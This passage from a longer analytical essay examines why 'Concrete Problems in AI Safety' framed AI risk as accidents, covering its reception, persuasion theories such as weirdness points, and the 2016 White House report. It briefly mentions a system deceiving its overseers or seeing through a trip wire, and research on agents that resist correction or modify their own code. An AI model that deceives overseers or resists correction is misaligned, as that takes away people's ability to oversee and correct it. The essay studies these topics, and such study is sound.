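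The critics are Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning professor. Both had written responses to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. By citing them, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sided with machine-learning researchers' most consistent complaint about this literature, that it was too speculative.

In this passage, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" addresses which discussions are productive and leaves open how likely any of the scenarios are. It does not endorse the view that superintelligence is impossible or harmless. Readers who expect extinction within twenty years and readers who think the whole idea absurd could both agree with every sentence.

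Amodei and colleagues say a little more about long-term risk in the later sections. In a survey of related work, they describe a "futurist community" that worries about superintelligent AI, and say that MIRI has studied some of the same problems at a more philosophical level. They expect their empirical approach to be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. In the conclusion they call small accidents "a very concrete threat", partly because such accidents could lead the public to lose trust in automated systems. They write that "larger accidents" are harder to gauge, but that it is prudent to develop an approach to safety that will still apply when systems are much more powerful. They don't say how large these accidents might be, and they never mention extinction.

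"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also doesn't discuss takeoff speed. It expects the problems it describes to become more important as AI advances, which would be true at any speed. The paper is therefore evidence only about the choice of an accident framing, not a gradual one.

The research method does suit a slow takeoff better, because it relies on trial and error. Amodei told Wiblin that he wanted to identify fundamental problems, work on them in present systems, and update the techniques as systems grew more powerful. But choosing this method doesn't require predicting a slow takeoff. Someone who gives a fast takeoff even odds can sensibly prepare for a slow one, where experiments have a chance to help.

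In the same interview, Amodei said that he preferred the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to "superintelligence" because no one knows whether a machine will "rocket past human level". He described this as uncertainty about takeoff and gave no sign of having concluded that it would be gradual.

### Winning over colleagues

There are four plausible reasons why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" framed risks as accidents: its authors wanted to win over colleagues, they wanted problems they could test, they needed wording that six people at several institutions could sign, and they disagreed with the superintelligence literature. All four could be true.

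The authors have said openly that they wanted to win people over. Amodei and Olah later helped to found the AI company Anthropic, and in a filmed conversation between the company's co-founders, Olah calls the paper "almost a kind of political project". (The transcripts don't name the speaker, but Amodei had just said that "Chris knows the story", and the speaker describes lobbying colleagues at Google Brain.) Olah recalls that many people didn't take safety seriously at the time. He says the aim was to collect problems that people already agreed were reasonable, and to find credible authors at different institutions. He talked to about twenty researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing the paper.

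Amodei had described a similar purpose about a year after the paper came out, which makes it less likely that Olah, speaking years later, remembered the plan as more deliberate than it had been. Amodei told Wiblin that machine-learning researchers largely thought AI safety was about malevolent machines rising up, and that those who knew better worried that talking about safety would feed such fears. He thought this "a silly state of affairs", and wanted to show that researchers could make systems safer without preying on anybody's fears. He thought they could even do work that pointed towards AGI, so long as AGI wasn't "every other word we say".

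In January 2014, Steinhardt discussed strategy with Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, and MIRI (2014) published paraphrased notes of the conversation. Steinhardt thought that cultural distance was a bigger obstacle for MIRI than the difficulty of its arguments. To interest other researchers in AI safety, he would point to bad outcomes from poorly engineered systems and to society's growing reliance on autonomous systems. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which he co-wrote, made a similar case two and a half years later. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted something similar, titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but that some people weren't excited about the framing.

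These notes are good evidence that at least one author recommended the accident framing because of how researchers would receive it. Nothing in them suggests he thought it was false. By the distinctions drawn earlier, this is a choice of emphasis, and the remaining question is whether it hid anything.

Amodei was apparently willing to talk about catastrophic AI risk in public. When Wiblin asked him on a podcast about the dangers of superhuman AI, he mentioned the fear that an AGI could destroy humanity and said he could see no reason in principle why it couldn't happen. In the conversation between Anthropic's co-founders, he does recall that in 2014 there were "some things you couldn't say". But he was agreeing with a remark that AI winters had left researchers wary of any ambitious idea, so the taboo covered high hopes for AI as well as fears about it.

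### Testability, signatures and disagreement

Much of the stated motivation for "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" concerns experiments. In Google's launch post, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and wanted to ground it in real machine-learning research. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) mentions that many researchers had wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. Launch posts are publicity, though, and describing its work as practical makes a company look good.

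But Amodei gave the same reason at length when he had less need to persuade his audience. Two months after the paper was published, Conn (2016) recorded him in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that is concerned about extinction. He said that he found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking and was glad someone was thinking about extreme scenarios. His difference with them was "more tactical". He wanted to guess that a system had a certain problem, test it, find which parts of the problem it had, and try again.

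In June 2017, Amodei, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system without a hand-written objective. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. The system fits a model of the reward that would explain these choices and trains to score well on that model, while the person continues to compare new clips. The method directly tries to address scalable oversight and reward hacking. This follow-up within a year suggests that the talk of experiments was not only a way to make the subject presentable.

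Testability is harder to separate from respectability than this suggests, because machine-learning researchers respect experiments, as Steinhardt knew. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) records his complaints that peer review forces people to write "in a very defensive way" and that researchers expect every paper to show one algorithm beating another, though such comparisons often tell them little. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he helped write a year later, has no such comparison, so it didn't meet all of the field's expectations.

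We can only infer whether getting six people to sign required milder wording. Olah wanted credible authors from several institutions, and OpenAI's launch post emphasizes the collaboration. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" thanks colleagues at Google and DeepMind for comments, but also the philosopher Toby Ord and others who worried about existential risk. All these people would have found a statement about productive discussion easier to accept than an estimate of the chance of extinction. Still, this doesn't show that anyone removed a stronger sentence to get a signature. Amodei told Conn that the co-authors turned out to share the same general perspective, in which case there may have been nothing to remove.

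Two of the six, Amodei and Steinhardt, had disagreed with the superintelligence literature for years. In October 2013, they met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to argue about what MIRI should be doing. Holden Karnofsky, who then co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, opened the meeting by recalling his many conversations with Amodei and Steinhardt about MIRI's "bad strategy", according to the transcript that MIRI published. Amodei was then a biophysicist and had no machine-learning colleagues whose approval he might have been seeking.

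He disagreed about the danger as well as the tactics. He told Wiblin that people at MIRI considered catastrophe the default outcome, or thought that avoiding it would require solving an incredibly hard mathematical problem, and that he generally agreed with neither claim. He thought there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make AGI safe would become clear as it got closer. He compared safety research to a fire alarm, which is worth installing even if the smoke usually comes from a barbecue.

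Sincere disagreement therefore explains much of the framing, at least for Amodei. Someone who believes that catastrophe is a tail risk, and that abstract argument about it is unproductive, would write roughly this paper for any audience. The wish to win over colleagues probably better explains the choice of problems, the recruitment of authors and the brevity of the passage on superintelligence.

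### How people received it

Amodei told Conn that the response was more positive than he had expected. Newspapers wrote about sensible engineers instead of killer robots. MIT Technology Review reported that Google was trying to "carve out a middle way" between alarm about superintelligent software and the complaint that such alarm was harming the field. Even Etzioni approved, and Amodei quoted him as saying that these were "the right people asking the right questions".

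Three months later Etzioni published his attack on *Superintelligence*. A prominent critic had therefore welcomed the accident framing and rejected the blunter one in the same year, which is about the closest thing to a comparison in this paper's history. The comparison is imperfect because engineers wrote the paper and a philosopher wrote the book, and because a list of experiments is easier to accept than a forecast about the fate of humanity. Etzioni was also praising a kind of work he had once proposed himself. In 1994 he and Daniel Weld had called on researchers to formalise Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot must not harm humans, and Amodei and colleagues cite this as an early call for safety research. He praised the work without endorsing worry about extinction.

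People who did worry about extinction could read the paper as on their side. By this time Karnofsky was at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder interested in risks from advanced AI. In a post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know how tractable those risks were, and disclosed that four of its authors were friends and technical advisers of the project. Amodei told Conn's listeners that if a system more powerful than humans had one of the paper's problems, the result would be some of Bostrom's scenarios.

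Machine-learning readers didn't always see that connection. Amodei told Wiblin that some people who saw the work finally understood how to do safety research, while others saw ordinary machine learning and couldn't tell what it had to do with AGI. The second group had accepted the research without accepting the reason for it, which is one risk of an accident framing.

### The objection that real accidents look different

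In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five problems with failures in practice. Their example of unsafe exploration was self-driving cars, which companies test on public roads to collect data. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. The software had failed to identify a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, and the human operator was looking at a phone. But Uber had expected its software to fail sometimes, and managers could check on operators afterwards but rarely did. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

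Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is a cancer-treatment adviser that IBM built for a hospital in Houston. The hospital spent 62 million dollars on it over five years. Privacy law kept the system from learning from patient records, so it relied on official guidelines and published studies. When a new drug changed the treatment of some lung cancers based on evidence from very few patients, the system didn't change its advice. Their example for side effects is a lawsuit about Netflix's competition to improve its recommendations, because the competition had exposed customers' private records.

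They conclude that the 2016 taxonomy covers the designer's control over the system but misses the people around it: inattentive operators, managers who don't check, and companies that accept harm to others because it is profitable. The Uber case supports them well, because no technical label fits what the managers did, even though several might fit what the car did. The Netflix case is weaker, because Amodei and colleagues had explicitly set privacy aside as a separate subject. The cancer adviser fits the original taxonomy quite well, as a case of an easily obtained substitute standing in for what doctors cared about. Three chosen cases can't show how often accidents are organisational, though one is enough to show that the taxonomy is incomplete.

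This criticism came from the opposite direction to MIRI's. Raji and Dobbe study deployed systems, and they found a taxonomy built around an imaginary robot still too theoretical. The accident framing's appeal to algorithm designers didn't automatically extend to people who investigate accidents.

### A broad field and a short list

People with no attachment to the 2016 paper's list of problems have since defended its strategy. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that tying AI safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who don't believe predictions of existential risk.

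To show how broad the field is, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed citations from eleven influential papers, and narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383 papers. The most common concern in these papers was noise and outliers, as when a classifier fails on corrupted images, followed by a lack of monitoring. The least common of their eight categories was "undesirable behavior", which includes work on agents that resist correction or modify their own code.

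The proportions depend heavily on how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched. They looked for "safe", "robust" and "align" together with terms for AI, and "robust" brings in a lot of ordinary statistics. They left out forums such as LessWrong and, apart from some influential preprints, most work that hadn't been peer reviewed, though much of the writing on catastrophic risk appears in those places. They acknowledge both gaps. The three drawbacks remain arguments rather than findings, because nobody can tell from counting papers whether talk of extinction drives people away. The review does show that hundreds of researchers do work that they or others call AI safety without needing a view on superintelligence.

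For someone worried about extinction, that is a mixed success, because if fixing a classifier that fails on blurry photographs counts as AI safety, the field can grow enormously while very little of the new effort goes toward preventing extinction. Hoffman made a related complaint about OpenAI and DeepMind, though not about the 2016 paper, in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. He suspected that the laboratories were mostly not working on problems relevant to superintelligence. If so, OpenAI would draw attention and money away from groups that studied the problem directly by presenting near-term work as a path to safe superintelligence. As evidence, he cited Open Philanthropy's largest grant to date, which had just gone to OpenAI.

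Amodei and Olah, who co-wrote the paper, have conceded part of this. Amodei told Wiblin that powerful systems would almost certainly have problems of their own that weren't on the list. He was less confident that anyone could identify those in advance, so he preferred to start with the ones he could see. Olah is harsher in the conversation between Anthropic's co-founders, where he says that the list "hasn't held up that well" and that these are "not really the right problems". He still thinks the paper mattered as an exercise in building consensus.

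"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was meant to cover problems that other researchers already found reasonable and could test on the systems of 2016. A system that understands its overseers well enough to deceive them met neither criterion, since most researchers would have found it far-fetched and nobody could have built one to experiment on. This probably explains why the paper mentions such a system only in passing, in a remark about an agent that sees through a trip wire.

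## The weirdness budget as a model of persuasion

By November 2014, about a year and a half before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared, people who worried about AI had written advice on how not to sound outlandish. That month, Peter Wildeford published *You have a set amount of "weirdness points". Spend them wisely* on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. He argued that a speaker can voice only so many strange views before listeners stop taking any of them seriously.

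Wildeford gave three psychological reasons. People tend to reject an idea that sounds absurd even when the evidence for it is strong. They also judge ideas by what others believe (social proof), so an idea with few believers starts at a disadvantage. And they let one trait affect their view of the whole person (the halo effect), so one strange habit makes everything else about a speaker seem strange. He thought the halo effect could also help, since one strange belief looks more ordinary when the speaker is ordinary in most other ways.

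He advised picking one cause and pushing it. Someone who asks friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen after death and demand open borders will meet a lot of resistance. He recommended dressing conventionally and supporting ordinary policies that are almost as good as the odd ones, such as better tax credits for low earners in place of a universal basic income. He also suggested leaving AI risk to MIRI and not talking about it much at 80,000 Hours. Less than three years later, however, 80,000 Hours published the interview in which Amodei discussed whether AGI could destroy humanity.

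He also recommended two opposite sales techniques. With the foot-in-the-door technique, the speaker asks for something small and works up. With the door-in-the-face technique, the speaker asks for something enormous, expects a refusal, and then asks for what they wanted all along. The outlandish first request makes the second look modest, but this approach is hard to reconcile with saving up one's weirdness.

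Wildeford opened the post by saying that he was sceptical and didn't think the evidence was very strong. He called for a proper literature review and some market research. In 2022 he wrote that people had taken the post more seriously than he wanted, and that he was unsure whether it had done more good than harm. By then he thought effective altruism had enough credibility to be weird, and that its weirdness had brought attention to neglected ideas such as AI risk.

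### Hollander's credits and Hanson's contrarians

A commenter told Wildeford that social psychologists already had a name for his idea, "idiosyncrasy credit". In *Conformity, Status, and Idiosyncrasy Credit*, Edwin Hollander (1958) was trying to explain why leaders have more freedom than anyone else to break and change their group's norms, even though groups seem to choose leaders who uphold those norms.

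Hollander answered that these things happen in sequence. A newcomer who conforms and is good at what the group does builds up favourable impressions, which Hollander called idiosyncrasy credit. He measured credit by how far a person can depart from the group's expectations before the group punishes them. Qualities that have nothing to do with the group's work, such as status elsewhere, also add to it, while recent odd behaviour uses it up. When it runs out, the others no longer see the person as a member.

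A person has a separate balance of credit in each group. Hollander's example was a fraternity member who grows a beard, which might be disastrous for one man's standing and barely matter for another's. The same deviation hurts a high-status member less than a marginal one. On this theory, Olah did well to look for credible co-authors at several institutions, because they had already earned credit with the researchers he wanted to reach. Yudkowsky's standing on LessWrong would have given him very little credit at an AI conference.

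Hollander agrees with Wildeford that tolerance is limited, but not that the amount is fixed. He also thinks a leader can lose status by playing safe when the group expects new ideas. His article presents a theory and reports no experiment of its own, and he concedes that a single balance held in everyone's mind is only an approximation.

Robin Hanson, the economist from the takeoff debate, had been giving contrarians similar advice since 2007, but for a different reason. In *How to be Radical*, he worries that radical choices will make a project fail, regardless of what people think of it. The founder of a company with a radical product often wants radical pay, working hours and management too, and any of these can make the company fail. If each radical choice has an 80 per cent chance of doing no serious damage, a company that makes two has a 64 per cent chance of survival, and one that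 makes ten has an 11 per cent chance. This is a good reason for a founder to keep working hours conventional, but it has no obvious bearing on whether to mention fast takeoff in a speech.

Hanson says in "Against Free Thinkers" (reprinted in *Our Thinking*, a collection of his posts) that people who support odd ideas are on average less discriminating about which ideas they support. A listener who hears an odd claim therefore has some reason to doubt the speaker's judgement. Hanson blames undiscriminating freethinkers, because anyone with real evidence for an odd idea first has to show that they aren't one.

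Hanson didn't think the penalty for seeming weird was always high. In *Dear Young Eccentric*, he writes that people who care about ideas overestimate how much everyone else does, and that one can get away with very strange abstract beliefs by being polite, punctual and modestly dressed. In *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose*, he separates credit from influence. He advises people who want credit for an idea to build a conventional career and adopt the idea once it is nearly respectable. If they mainly want the idea to spread, they can be contrarian early, though he still advises them to be conventional about everything else. Safety advocates mostly say they want influence, so Hanson's advice gives them less reason for caution than the slogan about weirdness points does.

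### What a second odd claim costs

If a speaker has a fixed stock of weirdness points, odd claims do no harm until the stock runs out, and then the speaker loses the audience. An advocate with points left could mention fast takeoff without losing any attention. A commenter on Wildeford's post proposed instead that there is no set amount, and that each odd claim reduces the audience's attention. In that model, mentioning fast takeoff always loses some attention but never the whole audience at once, and it is sometimes worth doing. Wildeford accepted this and similar criticisms as refinements, and agreed that people can earn points as well as spend them.

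Hanson's argument about judgement fits the gradual penalty better, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a listener thinks half of all speakers are careful and half are credulous. A careful speaker has a 20 per cent chance of endorsing any particular odd claim, and a credulous one has a 40 per cent chance. After one odd claim, the listener should lower the probability that the speaker is careful from 50 per cent to 33. A second claim lowers it to 20 per cent and a third to 11, so the first claim causes the largest drop.

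The weirdness budget model assumes the claims are unrelated, as veganism and open borders more or less are. But "AI could be catastrophic" and "it could happen very fast" belong to the same argument. A careful person who accepts the first is more likely than most to accept the second, so accepting the second reveals less about their judgement. The model is therefore a better guide to which causes to combine than to which parts of one argument to leave out, at least for listeners who can see how the parts connect.

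Adding a weaker claim to a strong one can make a case less persuasive, even if the weaker claim isn't odd. In a 2012 post in *Our Thinking*, Hanson discusses a paper on this effect, called the presenter's paradox. Across seven studies, presenters included every favourable point they had, as if the audience would add them together, while the audience took something closer to an average. If one argument deserves 8 out of 10 and another 4, the presenter expects 12 and the audience gives 6. The studies involved tasks like assembling product bundles, so the effect may not carry over to warnings about extinction. If it does, an advocate who finds the case for fast takeoff less convincing than the case for danger has a reason to leave out fast takeoff, whether or not it sounds strange.

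In *Spend Writing Weirdness Points Well*, the essayist Gwern applies the budget to style and suggests that the stranger the content, the more conventional the form should be. He thinks polish and prestigious affiliations make readers more tolerant of strange ideas. His main evidence is that Bostrom and Yudkowsky write about many of the same ideas, but people have mocked Yudkowsky far more. Bostrom was at Oxford and wrote like an academic, so the comparison can't separate the effect of prestige from that of style. Neither protected Bostrom completely, given what the anonymous AAAI fellow said about him in Etzioni's article.

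### When oddness pays

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, published another account in 2015. She thought that most odd traits put off many people and strongly attract a few, so whether a trait helps depends on what the speaker needs. A trait that 90 per cent of people dislike and 10 per cent love is terrible for keeping a job or being taken seriously on routine matters, because those require nearly everyone to think the speaker is basically all right. The same trait may be excellent for finding people to fund an experimental research organisation, which takes only a handful of enthusiasts.

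She also noticed that a second odd view loses few extra listeners if it puts off the same people as the first. Suppose each of two views drives away half of an audience of 100. A speaker who voices both keeps about 25 listeners if the views put people off independently, and 50 if they put off the same people.

Grace argued that people who want to spread a belief can't ignore the listeners who leave, because listeners who dislike a speaker tend to think less of whatever the speaker was promoting. But strange views often make more sense together. Cryonics sounds less ambitious coming from someone who also expects computers to run human minds one day, and a warning about AI may make more sense once the listener knows how quickly the speaker thinks AI could advance.

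Her model gives an innocent explanation for why an advocate might speak bluntly to one audience and mildly to another, which can look suspicious. An advocate recruiting researchers needs only a few people who care enough to change careers, and can be blunt even if that puts off the others. Before a parliamentary committee, the same advocate needs to persuade most of the members. Adjusting the tone would be sensible even for someone with no fear of embarrassment and nothing to hide.

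### Saving as a habit

An audience's tolerance for odd ideas can also grow. Wildeford used universal basic income as an example of an odd policy in 2014. By 2016, as another commenter pointed out, Finland was planning a trial, and 64 per cent of Europeans in one poll said they would vote for it. A 2020 reply on the same forum argued that effective altruists should spend more effort on winning tolerance, for instance by making odd predictions that come true, and less on rationing what they already had.

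The reply's more serious objection was that keeping quiet about strange ideas becomes a habit. People who do it because their audience dislikes those ideas can easily come to dislike them too. A movement that tries to look normal will also attract people who prefer normal ideas, and they may have little patience for the original thinkers it started with. The reply offered no evidence that this had happened, and its author was unsure whether a group could avoid it.

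Thinking about weirdness can also hurt people already anxious about it. One commenter had joined effective altruism as a self-confessed oddball and taken comfort in the thought that being liked had nothing to do with doing good. The idea of weirdness points took that comfort away, because every odd habit now seemed to make the world worse. The commenter became more afraid to do anything and, they suspected, harder to like.

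### Minorities that don't give way

According to Hollander's theory, newcomers should conform first and dissent later. The French psychologist Serge Moscovici thought that people with no standing could change minds by sticking to their position. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment that Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux published in 1969. Six people took a test that showed they all had normal colour vision, and then named the colours of a series of blue slides. Two of them worked for the experimenters and called the slides green.

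When the two said "green" every time, the other four said it in 8.42 per cent of their answers. When the two said "green" only two-thirds of the time, the figure fell to 1.25 per cent, which was not reliably different from the 0.25 per cent among people who answered privately without that influence. In 1976 Moscovici and Lage compared minorities with majorities. The table gives the share of "green" answers from the real participants; the share in a control group was 1.22 per cent.

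| Who called the slides green | Consistently | Inconsistently |
|---|---|---|
| Two people out of six | 10.07% | 0.75% |
| Four people out of six | 40.16% | 12.07% |

A majority got about four times as much public agreement as an equally consistent minority. But when participants later sorted colours between blue and green on their own, only those who had faced the consistent minority had shifted the point at which they began to see green. Moscovici concluded that people go along with a majority to avoid trouble, whereas a consistent minority makes them look again at what they are judging.

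Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), in *Studies in Social Influence*, tried to show that this private change affected perception as well as what people said. After staring at a blue slide, people see yellow-orange on a blank screen, and after a green slide they see something closer to red-purple. Thirty-six female students reported these afterimages before and after hearing a woman call blue slides green. The experimenters told some that 18.2 per cent of earlier participants agreed with her, and others that 81.8 per cent did. Those who thought she was in the minority shifted towards red-purple by about half a standard deviation once she had left the room. Those who thought she was in the majority didn't, and neither did a control group of ten more students who never heard her answers. Nobody in either main group admitted being influenced.

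Moscovici and Personnaz called the phenomenon "more suggestive than it is firmly established". They got the result again in a second experiment, but other researchers have had mixed success repeating it. Each main group had only 18 people. Afterimages also seem to start in the retina, so it would be surprising if a stranger's opinion could change them. The original finding about public answers is easier to believe, though the effect is small.

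If the laboratory finding carries over to AI, an advocate with no credit can still make progress by repeating the same unpopular claim, though there may be little sign of it at first. But the people in the laboratory were judging the colour of slides, which had no bearing on their careers, and they risked nothing by listening to a stranger for half an hour. An advocate can also be consistent without saying everything, for example by always talking about accidents and never about takeoff.

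Stubbornness can also backfire. Butera and colleagues report experiments by Gabriel Mugny in which people read texts by groups with unpopular views on subjects such as ecology and the army. Some texts were "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, while others were only "rather" in favour on some themes. Readers found both kinds equally consistent, but the milder wording generally won more open agreement. The academics Hobbhahn spoke to also preferred the less confident version of his warning.

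### Radicals who help moderates

One of Wildeford's commenters argued that strange people help their allies. Vegans make vegetarians look less strange, and campaigners for a total smoking ban make a ban in restaurants look reasonable. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect. Radicals can also hurt their allies if they make the whole movement look unreasonable.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in all, one about animal rights and one about the climate. The description of the moderate group stayed the same, while the other group in the movement varied. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical and supported them more.

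In the experiments, radical tactics made milder advocates more acceptable, but a radical agenda didn't. A person who predicts sudden superintelligence is making a radical claim by ordinary means, such as books and interviews. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that Yudkowsky's warnings had this effect, or that milder advocates can leave fast takeoff to him and benefit from the contrast.

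### A rule for leaving a claim out

Suppose an advocate is about to address 1,000 people. Claim A is that AI could be catastrophic, and claim B is that it could happen very fast. If she makes only claim A, 40 per cent of them accept it. If she makes both, 25 per cent accept A and 10 per cent accept B. (These figures are invented.) B makes little sense without A, so the 100 people who accept B are among the 250 who accept A.

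Leaving B out wins her 150 more people for A and loses her 100 for B. She should leave it out if

(0.40 − 0.25) × value of A > 0.10 × value of B,

where the value of A is the good that comes of one more person accepting A, and the value of B is the further good if that person accepts B as well. B therefore has to be worth more than one and a half times as much as A to earn its place. If the two are worth the same, she gets 400 units of good by leaving B out and 350 by including it. If B is worth twice as much as A, including it gives 450.

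So far, the value of A has not depended on whether B is true. But people who accept only A will probably support something like testing each new system and tightening the rules when a test goes badly. That works only if takeoff is slow enough to leave time between a bad test and a catastrophe.

Let p be the probability that B is true. Suppose a person who accepts only A does one unit of good if takeoff is slow and none if it is fast, so the value of A is 1 − p. A person who accepts both claims prepares for either case and does one unit of good in both, so the value of B is the difference, p. The advocate should now leave B out only if 0.15 × (1 − p) > 0.10 × p, which is true when p is below 60 per cent. At 30 per cent, leaving B out gives 280 units and including it gives 205. At 80 per cent, leaving it out gives 80 units and including it gives 130.

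The full message becomes the better choice at a lower probability of fast takeoff if hearing half of it is worse than hearing none. People who prepare only for a slow takeoff might become falsely confident and let developers go ahead with something they would otherwise have stopped. If each of them does half a unit of harm when takeoff is fast, the threshold probability drops from 60 to 40 per cent.

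Christiano, who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, should leave it out of this speech on either version, while Yudkowsky, who considers it the likely outcome, should include it. They could be equally honest and equally indifferent to their reputations, and still give different speeches to the same audience. An advocate who doesn't mention fast takeoff may therefore simply think it's unlikely.

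The answer also depends on how many people the advocate needs to persuade. If a bill passes once 30 per cent of the audience accept A, she should leave B out, because adding it would reduce acceptance of A from 40 per cent to 25. If she wants 50 people to start preparing for a fast takeoff, she has to mention it. The most important figure is the 15-point loss from adding B, which the studies of machine-learning researchers don't measure.

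She may not have to choose between the two claims if she can speak to the same people twice. Under Hollander's theory, she could make claim A first, earn some trust, and raise B later, when it would hurt her credibility less. Hobbhahn did much the same within a single conversation. A speaker with ten minutes before a committee can't do this, and may never be invited back.

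## Presenting AI risk to governments as accidents

In mid-2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held five public workshops on AI, including one in Pittsburgh on safety and control. It also asked for written comments and received 161. OSTP published the resulting report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that October.

The federal report did discuss superintelligence, describing an intelligence explosion and acknowledging that people could end up "extinct at worst". But it noted that this story had long appeared in science fiction, and it agreed with private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

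They argued that the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not the fears are justified. They thought the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to work on milder ones that already existed, such as security, privacy and safety, and to fund some research on the long term.

Presenting AI risk as accidents works best if takeoff is slow. A government that expected a fast takeoff would want other policies in place beforehand, such as the power to halt a project. In a footnote, the officials called an intelligence explosion "far from certain" and thought it plausible that machine intelligence would keep growing gradually even after it passed the human level.

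President Obama was more explicit in an interview with Wired, quoted in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). He thought it somewhat prudent to watch for signs of general intelligence. If it came into view over three or five decades, he said, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out".

MIRI also published excerpts from the written comments. Bostrom recommended four "shovel ready" research topics: overseeing systems that get little feedback, making sure people can interrupt them, preventing reward hacking, and teaching them human values. The excerpt doesn't mention extinction, though MIRI warned that it had cut important context. Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, was blunter and didn't tell officials that small failures would come first. He wrote that nobody should approach the final development of super-intelligent machines with a "try-it-and-see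 methodology", and that researchers needed a theory they could apply before running such a machine, even in tests.

Other respondents welcomed work on accidents and dismissed worries about superintelligence. AAAI said in its submission that most AI researchers were sceptical of the prospects Bostrom described, but it also asked the government to fund a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". X, Google's former experimental laboratory, endorsed the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" as the right ones for making safer products. The US Chamber of Commerce thought fears of rogue AI rested on a mistaken belief that machines could become sentient. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that "fanciful doomsday scenarios belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Several of these groups had an interest in avoiding regulation, but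 officials could easily see that accidents were the respectable concern.

MIRI called the White House report "very promising" because officials had acknowledged the debate and recommended long-term research. The press was less solemn. PCMag headlined its article *White House: We're researching AI, but don't worry about killer robots* (Mlot, 2016) and opened it with a remark about the movies.

Officials may also have felt some pressure to seem respectable. They had compared AI's promise to that of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) suspected that they knew the comparison was too modest and made it to avoid alarming the public, though this is only a guess about their motives.

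### The proposal to say "AI accidents"

A year later, on 1 October 2017, Lee Sharkey published the clearest written case for choosing words with such audiences in mind, *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sharkey (2017) urged safety advocates to say "AI accidents" in many of the places where they had been saying "AI risk".

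Sharkey adopted the definition of an accident in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Under that definition, a household robot that cooks the cat because someone told it to cook something for dinner could be on the same scale as a superintelligence that destroys the world because its designers asked it to make paperclips. The scale could also include the "Flash Crash" of 2010, in which US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour.

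"AI risk" sounds like it covers every danger from AI, but advocates often used it to mean only catastrophe from superintelligence. People who worried about self-driving cars but not extinction then had to say they weren't worried about "AI risk", which made the two camps look further apart than they were. If both camps talked about accidents, they would agree that accidents are worth preventing and disagree only about how large those accidents could get.

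Sharkey wanted to avoid what he called "dismissal by science fiction" among newcomers. The word "accident" implies that harm can occur without malice from people or the machine. Newcomers can start from cases they already believe in and work up to superintelligence in small steps.

Sharkey argued that a ministry official who raises extinction in front of superiors risks ridicule, so the subject may never come up. If the agenda item is "AI accidents", it covers accidents of all sizes, including catastrophes, unless someone excludes them.

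He made a similar point about engineers, who talk about preventing car accidents and bridge collapses and would find it strangely vague to work on "car risk" or "bridge risk".

Like Steinhardt in 2014, Sharkey recommended the accident framing because of how audiences would react, but he also thought the new term was more accurate. He advised keeping the older terms where they fit, accepted that some catastrophic risks aren't accidents, and made no claim about takeoff speed. He was recommending a change of wording that people could adopt without hiding their beliefs.

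People who weren't trying to sound mild had also used the word "accident". Sharkey traced it to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who warned in 1984 that people expose themselves to accidents when they let a servant choose how to carry out their wishes. In 2012 the University of Cambridge reported that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, felt in his pessimistic moments that an AI accident was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease.

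The White House report shows a weakness in Sharkey's plan. Sharkey hoped that listeners would start with the Flash Crash and go on to consider superintelligence, but they can stop at any point. The officials had already accepted that small and large AI dangers were connected, and took this as a reason to work on the small ones. Listeners can also set a topic aside easily, as the officials did in one paragraph.

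Sharkey didn't test whether the phrase "AI accidents" worked. One commenter suggested trying it in the next survey of AI researchers, but another warned that researchers might approve of preventing accidents because they were thinking of car crashes. Only a public policy student described how people reacted in practice. The student usually got funny looks when mentioning AI risks, and planned to try the phrase on classmates.

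### What the commenters disliked

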